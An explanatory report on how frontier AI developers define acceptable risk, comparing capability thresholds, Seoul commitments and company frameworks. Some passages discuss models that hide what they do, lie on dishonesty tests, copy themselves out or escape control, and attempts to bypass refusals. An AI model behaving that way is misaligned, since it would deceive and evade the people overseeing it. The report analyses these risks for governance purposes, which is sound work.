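# Acceptable risk in AI safety documents: the hazards developers list and the limits they set

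## What a risk acceptance criterion is, and what a list of hazards leaves out

Acceptable risk is the amount of possible harm that a person, a company or a society will tolerate to get something it wants. The idea has a long history in engineering and medicine, because some danger remains in any reactor or drug, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" models) publish documents about how those models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. These documents describe dangers, tests and safeguards, often at length, but a reader may not be able to find in them how much risk the company considers too much, or whether the company decided that before it saw its own test results.

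### Hazard, risk and tolerable risk

Safety engineers have fixed meanings for most of the words involved. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guide breaks probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A model that can talk a novice through producing a pathogen is a hazard under these definitions. The risk from it depends on how many people with bad intentions can use it, how often one of them gets as far as an attack, and whether anyone can contain the attack.

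Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Some always remains, so an ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. The guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, distinguishes them in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. People treat "broadly acceptable" risks as trivial, while they put up with larger "tolerable" risks in return for benefits, provided that someone keeps those risks as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP principle). Under either usage, deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires a value judgment that no test of a model can supply.

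A risk acceptance criterion turns that judgment into a rule for when an organisation may take a risk, set before anyone assesses the system. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term "risk threshold" for only one type of criterion, a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Other types allow an organisation to accept a risk if it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, if it uses the best available technology, or if the people exposed have consented.

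HSE sorts criteria by the principle behind them. An equity-based criterion holds that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, and it usually sets a maximum level of risk. A utility-based criterion weighs the cost of each safeguard against the harm it would prevent. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE objects to relying on utility alone because it sets no upper limit on risk. If every available safeguard costs more than it is worth, a utility-based criterion permits the risk, however large.

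### Where the criterion enters

Risk management standards differ in detail but share a sequence, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides into five stages. In planning, an organisation sets the scope of the exercise and its criteria. In identification, it lists the hazards and the events that could follow from them. In analysis, it estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. In evaluation, it compares those estimates with the criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it moves to mitigation ("treatment" in some standards), where it adds safeguards, estimates the residual risk and evaluates again. It repeats these steps until the risk is acceptable or the project stops.

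Organizations apply a risk criterion when they evaluate a risk, but they have to define it beforehand. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management (ISO, 2018), therefore places the definition of risk criteria ahead of identification, analysis and evaluation. Koessler and colleagues say that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that an estimated risk is acceptable, and a limit fixed in advance prevents this.

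Risk enumeration means listing and describing hazards, which covers identification and perhaps some of the analysis. A company can do this conscientiously over hundreds of pages and describe its safeguards thoroughly without ever carrying out an evaluation that an outsider could check. It still decides whether the risk is acceptable when it releases the model or holds it back. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, observe that a company without an explicit tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which third parties then have trouble scrutinising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes risk tolerances in AI as often implicit in company policies and practices.

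Readers will meet four kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is a developer's standing policy on catastrophic risk, explaining how the developer manages that risk and why its practices keep the risk acceptable. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its tests, results and safeguards. In a periodic risk report, a developer assesses the risk from all its current models together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several older industries rely on safety cases, and Ziosi and colleagues find that a few AI developers are starting to use them for particular risks.

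A criterion fits most naturally in the framework, which a company can write before a given model exists. Readers would then look in system cards and risk reports for a comparison of the model's risk with that criterion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, notes that developers use system cards to present risk reduction implicitly, for example through evidence that a model will not produce weapons-related content. Such evidence helps a reader estimate the residual risk, but the reader still needs a limit to judge whether that risk is small enough.

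### Two hazards, two limits

Suppose an assessment of a system finds two hazards. Hazard A has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Hazard B has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 5. This list is more precise than most real assessors could hope for, but without a limit on acceptable risk, nobody can tell from it whether to go ahead.

Now suppose the operator has decided to accept no more than 0.2 expected deaths a year. Expected deaths are the probability of each hazard times the number of deaths it would cause, summed over all the hazards. Hazard A contributes 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 and hazard B contributes 1/100 × 5 = 0.05. The total is 0.15, so the system is within the limit.

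A second operator has a different rule, under which no event that kills 1,000 people may have a probability above 1 in 100,000 a year. The probability of hazard A is ten times that limit, so the system fails. Eliminating hazard B would reduce expected deaths to 0.1 a year, but the system would still fail this rule until the probability of hazard A was cut tenfold.

Both kinds of rule have real counterparts. Koessler and colleagues explain that a risk threshold can be a single value, such as an expected number of deaths, or several pairs of likelihood and severity, and regulators who set limits on deaths seem to prefer the pairs. Regulators can plot the pairs on an F/N diagram, with the number of deaths (N) on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of events with at least that many deaths (F) on the vertical axis. The limit is a downward-sloping line, so deadlier events have to be rarer.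 If the second operator drew such a line through its limit and made the permitted frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths, an event with 5 deaths could have a probability of at most 1 in 500 a year, so Hazard B, at 1 in 100, would also fail.

Risk limits reflect a disagreement about large accidents. A limit on expected deaths treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster the same as 1,000 deaths in separate accidents, while a special ceiling on disasters treats the single disaster as worse. HSE's publications support both approaches. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a note on major chemical hazards that HSE has since withdrawn, prefers expected deaths as its measure because research had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to scale. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* says that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

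It also matters whether a limit applies to each hazard separately or to the whole system. Under a limit of 0.12 expected deaths a year, the two hazards each pass separately but fail together, because their total is 0.15. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers tend to decide what is acceptable one risk at a time in their frameworks, and often leave out, or leave implicit, how the risks add up.

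Limits on expected harm are also hard to apply to the most extreme outcomes, which account for much of the worry about AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Taken literally, this means that any system with the slightest chance of causing one breaks every limit on expected harm, so the rule cannot be used to distinguish a careful release from a reckless one. Counting lives avoids the infinity, but the rule remains hard to use. With about 8 billion people alive, the first operator's limit of 0.2 expected deaths would allow a chance of human extinction of 1 in 40 billion a year, which no test of a model could plausibly confirm. An organisation that takes such outcomes seriously probably has to state a separate tolerable probability for them, or admit that it is using some other kind of rule.

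### Why a severity figure is only half a limit

ISO/IEC say the purpose of determining tolerable risk for a hazardous event is to state what is acceptable "with respect to both components of risk", meaning the probability of harm and its severity. Frontier AI developers have mostly specified only severity. For example, a policy might cover any event that causes more than 100 deaths. It would apply in the same way whether the event had a probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. The threshold determines which events the policy covers, but not how likely the company will allow them to be.

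Real frameworks contain figures like these. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, mostly as they stood in 2025, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. xAI's set its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept, and they found no developer among the twelve that stated its tolerance in terms of both severity and probability.

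By contrast, the American aviation limit that Koessler and colleagues cite specifies both a harm and its maximum acceptable probability: failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also sketch a possible AI equivalent, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Developers have begun to specify X, but not Y.

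A company's staff can still use a severity figure to decide which scenarios to study. Leaving out probability also does not always favour the developer. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company which asks only whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm may set its limits too strictly, because the people who would misuse the model may never get access to it, or society may have strengthened its defences in the meantime.

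### Five questions about any limit

Before an outsider can check a release decision against a limit, five things have to be clear:

1. What quantity does the limit apply to? It might be deaths, the probability of an event, a model's score on a test, or the risk that a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.
2. At what level does the limit sit?
3. Did the developer fix it before the assessment?
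4. Who judges whether the model is within it?
5. What follows if the model is not?

The second operator's ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year answers the first two questions, but doesn't show whether the operator wrote it down before seeing the estimate for hazard A. The people who built the system, who had a stake in a low number, may also have made the estimate. And "fail" could mean anything from cancellation to a two-week delay and more safeguards.

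### What companies promised in Seoul

AI companies have promised to set limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai, agreed to voluntary commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. More companies had joined by February 2025.

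In the commitments, which AGORA (2024) archives in full, companies agree to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They are to explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. They must also have explicit processes for a model that meets or exceeds the "pre-defined thresholds", and may develop and deploy it further only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

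This promise is fairly strong on timing and on the consequences of a breach. A company has to set the thresholds first, and has to stop if it cannot keep risk below them. The phrase "in the extreme" makes the requirement to stop slightly unclear. It could describe how drastic the response is, or it could limit the promise to exceptional cases. The UK government leaned towards the second reading when its press release rendered the phrase as "in the most extreme circumstances".

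The text is weaker on who judges the risk. It doesn't specify who decides which risks are "deemed intolerable". Home governments and other trusted actors should have input into the thresholds "as appropriate", but the companies assess residual risk and need only explain how outsiders take part in that assessment, "if at all".

The commitments specify no level of risk. A closing note lets companies define thresholds through model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other risk factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. This freedom fits poorly with the promise to keep risks below a threshold, which makes literal sense only if the threshold is a level of risk. If a company defines its threshold as a capability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, the promise means something only if the company also claims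 that a model below that threshold, or above it with the right safeguards, poses a risk people should tolerate. The commitments do not require companies to quantify that claim or even state it.

When Stelling and colleagues did their study, twelve companies had published frameworks, while six that had made the commitment, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. The thresholds in the published frameworks are largely qualitative or based on capabilities, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that the field still lacks widely agreed criteria for when a risk passes from acceptable to intolerable. So most developers took the first option on the Seoul list and tied their decisions to what a model can do, which is far easier to test than the chance that somebody gets hurt.

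## Capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

A developer sets a capability threshold by describing an ability it considers dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through making a known pathogen, and promising to add safeguards to any model that has it. The promise is fairly easy to follow except for the last step, in which somebody must decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the case for capability thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A limit on the computation used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less computation. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm and work in aviation, but thinks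 AI developers would struggle to use them for now. Developers have no long record of accidents to learn from, their systems may fail in unprecedented ways, and the consequences depend on how society uses the technology. Setting a limit on risk would also mean settling disagreements about values with people outside the companies. The Forum therefore calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, since they are more closely linked to harm than computation limits and easier to measure than risk. It concedes that they can miss how people would use a system after release.

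That omission can matter a lot. Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of producing a known pathogen from 1% to 3%. If 10 people try in a year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If 1,000 try, it rises from 10 to 30. The added risk is a hundred times greater in the second case, but tests of the model would give the same result in both.

### From a test score to a safeguard

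The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm was out of reach with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's definition of severe harm and its requirement for measurability both limit which capabilities it tracks. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

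Each tracked category has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, this means giving people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help than 2021 tools could, enough for them to create known threats. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a novel pathogen comparable to the worst known ones. Most of these definitions have no numerical cutoff. The main exception is the Critical level for AI research, which a model reaches if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

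To find out whether a model has reached a capability level, OpenAI first runs automated tests. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, adds the best available supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might get out of the model. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level.

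The score goes into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which weighs it with all the other evidence. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies and testing by outside experts.

If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI's staff list how severe harm could occur in the planned deployment. For each way, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and an "efficacy threshold". They put the results and an assessment of the residual risk in a second report. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet defined safeguards for Critical models in 2025, so the framework requires it to halt further development of such a model until it has.

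### Where a risk limit would sit

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold identifies a model that could cause extreme harm without further safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold determines whether the developer may release that model once the safeguards are in place. A limit on risk belongs at the deployment threshold. It could be, for example, a maximum yearly chance that the release leads to an attack with thousands of deaths.

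Developers define acceptable risk in qualitative terms. In the Forum's survey of its members, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms". Staff can use these phrases to decide what to consider, but two careful people could read the same safeguards report and disagree about whether the model passes.

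The Forum's argument about measurement is persuasive for the capability threshold. But a company that finds the probability of catastrophe too hard to estimate still has to judge, a few weeks later, whether the remaining probability is small enough. It makes that judgment without a number and mostly in private, although the Forum says that inclusive public debate should determine what balance of risk and benefit is acceptable.

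At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group bases this judgment on the model's capability, the threat model, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who can accept or reject it. A board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, and believed these now sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. In tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what refusal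 rate would have been too low.

In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework. Its September announcement still used the 2025 definition of Critical and test of sufficiency.

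Google DeepMind comes closer to writing an acceptance rule. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) has a section on "risk acceptance determination". The framework relies on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear earlier. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to give staff time to respond. If staff decide that a model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, their response may include changing the alert threshold.

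Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches none of these levels acceptable to develop and release, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe or significant risk. The Seoul commitments did not require companies to make this claim about models below a threshold, so having it in writing is useful, although it includes no figure.

Above the thresholds, the rule becomes circular, because a model that could help with a weapon or a cyberattack poses an acceptable risk if Google DeepMind assesses that the safeguards have brought the risk "to an acceptable level". The company will consider factors including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and how often similar harms have happened. It must also apply its recommended level of security against theft of the model, or judge that another level is adequate. A note adds that the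 assessments will often involve subjective analysis, and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". One commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Version 3.1 also changed the treatment of misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. In an earlier version, Google DeepMind had called its misalignment levels exploratory and said that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria" (quoted in the review by Stelling and colleagues). It has since merged misalignment with the risks of automated AI research and introduced a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to hide what it does and to recognise its circumstances. A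 model at that level is now acceptable for external release and high-risk internal use if the safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or if the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Misalignment therefore now has the same kind of acceptance rule as the other risks. The rule does not cover further development, and it gives no numerical probability for "very unlikely".

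### Starting from outcomes, or from numbers

In its framework, which the Forum calls outcome-focused, Meta first lists catastrophic outcomes, then the scenarios that could lead to each one, then the abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible. One outcome is the automated compromise of a company network that follows best security practice. The matching scenario involves a chain of break-ins leading to ransom or the theft of important secrets, and one ability that would enable it is solving complex hacking challenges at a professional's level.

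Meta then sorts models into three levels. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarised these levels from the July 2025 version. At the moderate level, a model gives no significant help with a scenario, and Meta may release it. At the high level, a model gives significant help but could not enable the whole scenario by itself, and Meta will not release it. At the critical level, a model could "uniquely" enable at least one complete scenario, and Meta will stop developing it.

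Meta's framework shows more clearly than OpenAI's sequence why a given ability matters, and it plainly ties each level to an action. But Meta does not state how likely a catastrophic outcome may be, and the boundary between moderate and high risk depends on the word "significant".

xAI's framework of August 2025 contains the most figures, and they do different jobs. Its misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage gives only a severity. The Future of Life Institute also found two limits on test results. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal set of questions that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. And it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models will state things that they do not believe. xAI uses the MASK figure as its threshold for loss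 of control.

A company can tell whether it has broken a limit of this kind, but it is much harder to know how much safety it gains by staying within it. A model that lies in 49% of MASK's cases would pass, and that rate doesn't show how likely people are to lose control of the model. The consequence of failing is also weak, since xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

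The table applies the five questions about limits to these four frameworks.

| Framework | What quantity? | What level? | Fixed beforehand? | Who judges? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | What a model can do or help someone do | High and Critical, mostly in words | Capability levels, yes. "Sufficiently" reduced risk, no | An internal group advises and company leaders decide | High: no release without adequate safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has defined them |
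| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | What a model can do or help someone do | Critical and tracked levels | Capability levels, yes. "Acceptable" residual risk, no | Google DeepMind, with outside experts as needed | No external release until the company finds the risk acceptable. Development may continue if security is adequate |
| Meta, July 2025 | How far a model enables a listed catastrophe | Moderate, high and critical, in words | Outcomes and levels, yes. Their probability, no | Meta | High: no release. Critical: development stops |
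| xAI, August 2025 | Restricted questions answered, and dishonesty on a test | Below 1 in 20, and below 1 in 2 | Yes | xAI, partly on its own set of questions | xAI "may" shut the system down for a time |

None of the four companies answers the second question with a probability of harm. On the third question, all four set something in advance, but only xAI set a measurable result for the finished model, and its measure is the furthest from actual harm.

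### Indicators of risk and indicators of control

Risk managers connect a limit on risk to things that engineers can measure by pairing key risk indicators with key control indicators. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, used this method as the standard for their study of twelve frameworks. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A key control indicator measures how well a protective measure works, for example by the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's refusals. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. A capability threshold is therefore a threshold on a risk indicator, and a safeguard threshold is one on a control indicator.

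The risk tolerance determines how strict each pair of capability and safeguard thresholds has to be. The developer uses a model of how harm could occur to show that the remaining risk will stay within the tolerance if the safeguards meet their threshold. The developer also leaves a margin for error, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and commits to pausing if the safeguards fall short.

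In the earlier pathogen example, if 1,000 people try each year, the model adds 20 expected successes. A developer that will tolerate at most 0.1 must cut the model's contribution by a factor of 200, which means stopping 99.5% of the help that would otherwise reach these people. If only 10 people try, the model adds 0.2 expected successes, so stopping half of that help would be enough. How strong the safeguard must be depends on the tolerance and on the number of people trying, and a developer that states neither cannot explain why it chose a particular strength. These inputs are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but anyone who disagreed with the result could see which input to dispute.

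Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of control indicators. Containment indicators cover security against theft or a model copying itself out. Deployment indicators cover safeguards against misuse. Assurance indicators cover evidence that a model will not escape control, which matters when the other two are not enough.

### What twelve frameworks contain

The study turns this standard into 65 weighted criteria, adapted from a risk management scheme that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, and scores twelve companies on each. Scores range from 0% for a criterion that a company does not mention, through 10% for one it barely acknowledges, to 100%. One researcher first scored three parts of the assessment, another scored the part on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. They scored promises such as "we may consider" lower than firm commitments.

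Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, followed by G42, an Emirati company, at 24%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

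| Part of the assessment | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A company that copied the best practices of all its competitors would get its lowest score in risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes tolerances and thresholds. Copying could bring large gains in governance, where at least one company already does most of what the study asks for. Anthropic leads overall because of its governance and safeguards, but it scored 21% on analysis and evaluation, the same as xAI and Google DeepMind.

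All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored under 10%. The companies did better at describing unacceptable outcomes in words, where Meta scored 75% and eight of the twelve scored at least 25%. They lost most of their marks on the other two requirements, because none stated a probability as well as a severity and almost none described how it had set a tolerance, whether by consulting outsiders or by justifying a departure from what other companies do.

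The criterion requires the product of probability and severity. This is stricter than necessary, since regulators often prefer to state the two separately, as pairs, but looser wording would not have raised any company's score much. Meta and OpenAI each scored 10% on this criterion, Meta for hoping that research on quantifying risks would improve, and OpenAI for its definition of severe harm.

For risk indicators, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored 50% for defining tiers of capability in words. Only four of the twelve companies scored above 10% for numerical thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much was meaningful. Uplift is the help a model adds to what someone could already do. Ten companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in the outside world, such as attackers becoming more skilled. The pathogen example would require such monitoring,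 because the number of people trying mattered as much as the model.

The results for control indicators are more uneven. G42 scored 90% for describing, level by level, how hard a model should be to steal. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75%. Google DeepMind earned its score by using a published scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND and giving reasons for each choice. OpenAI scored 10% here, but it had the best description of safeguards against misuse, at 75%. It says such safeguards could resist attempts to bypass refusals, catch misuse in time through monitoring, and restrict access to people the company trusts. No company scored above 10% for measurable versions of these safeguards. Eight companies had no control indicators for a model that might escape control.

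According to Stelling and colleagues, no company justified in advance the claim that meeting its safeguard thresholds would keep residual risk within its tolerance. It is hard to see how one could, since none had stated the probability part of its tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for explaining how its security levels relate to particular threats.

Developers scored somewhat higher on commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each received 50%, although xAI's commitment was heavily hedged. Most of the others scored 25% or less.

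These results weaken one defence of the current approach. Developers can set measurable thresholds for safeguards even though, as the Frontier Model Forum rightly says, historical data cannot show how likely an AI-enabled attack is. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as examples, that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's refusals should succeed, or that the model should refuse more than 99% of dangerous requests. Developers already run such tests, as OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for Astra shows, and they could announce the pass mark beforehand. Whether a model passed would still depend on how hard the testers tried, and the mark would be somewhat arbitrary without a risk tolerance, but outsiders could at least check whether the company had kept to it.

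### Does xAI have a numerical safeguard?

The Future of Life Institute credits xAI with quantitative thresholds, including a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. Yet Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% for numerical safeguards against misuse. These assessments seem hard to reconcile, because a minimum refusal rate was one of the safeguards Stelling and colleagues looked for, and xAI's limit is much the same as refusing more than 95% of restricted questions.

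The most likely explanation is that the two assessments counted different things. The Future of Life Institute recorded that a number existed, but noted that it had no connection to any specific threat scenario or safeguard, and that xAI didn't specify how measures such as its input and output filters would be triggered, adjusted or evaluated against it. A control indicator needs that connection, because it sets how well a particular protection must work once a model reaches a particular capability. xAI's limit applies to the behaviour of the model as a whole, whatever its capabilities. The study may also have given the number some credit, since a score of 10% on its scale means that a company has barely acknowledged the criterion.

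xAI has a numerical limit on a test result but hasn't shown that the limit controls the risk. In the pathogen example, if would-be attackers got 1 in 20 of the model's answers and benefited in proportion, the model would add one expected success a year with 1,000 people trying, ten times the hypothetical tolerance. With 10 people trying, it would add 0.01, well within the tolerance. Real attackers might also do better than the test suggests, because they can rephrase a question that the model has refused. xAI's limit could be too loose or stricter than necessary, and outsiders can't easily check because the questions are internal to the company.

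### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company with strong private practices would score badly if its document gave little detail, and a company could score well for detailed promises that it broke. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite its commitment to share its evaluation results. The scores also depend more on whether a process exists than on how good it is. A developer could earn credit for a precise capability threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

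Every step of the scoring involves judgment, from setting the weights to deciding whether a framework "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can challenge individual scores. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Other organisations' rankings differ. AI Lab Watch, which looks at company conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while the two score almost the same here. The standard is also deliberately ambitious, since it measures a young industry against practices that others developed over decades. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company controls 18% of its risk, and a gap of a few points between two companies means very little.

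The finding about probability is more reliable than the ranking because it uses no weights and requires very little interpretation. A reader can check it by looking for the figure in a framework.

Several of the documents have changed since the study. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic published version 3 in February 2026. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 followed in April and replaced the statement on misalignment that had counted against the company. The change would probably raise Google DeepMind's score for covering that risk, but its acceptance rules still do not include a probability.

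## How standards shift: revisions, competitors and benefits

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since it published the first version in September 2023. The policy was the first frontier safety framework, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. A company can move a limit after setting it by rewriting the text, tying its safeguards to what competitors do, or weighing the risk against the benefits of going ahead, and Anthropic has done all three.

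### What the early versions promised

Versions 1 and 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described levels of capability and the safeguards a model would need at each one, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under version 2, Anthropic could deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold, once it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and retested the model to confirm that it needed nothing stronger. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic gave no number for the acceptable level, but the level did not depend on how dangerous other companies' models were.

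Anthropic has twice changed a requirement at around the time it had to meet it, each time with a plausible explanation. Version 1 of its policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a threshold. In October 2024 the company admitted in its online version log (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer and that its methods could not predict one confidently. Version 2.0 dropped the figure. In May 2025, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal one, and that the bigger danger was large numbers of users getting around its refusals. Eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

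Revisions can also tighten a rule, or tighten it in one way and loosen it in another. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered only damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, it has covered events comparable to COVID-19, which is stricter. But to meet the threshold, a model now has to be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to be able to give a capable team significant help.

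### The collective-action argument

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic says its earlier policy promised to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers did, but the danger to society depends on all developers. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

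The company therefore divided its policy into a two-column table. The first column lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse. The second lists recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Williams and Freund point out that some of these recommendations had been Anthropic's own commitments. One of them is security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, known as Security Level 4 on RAND's scale.

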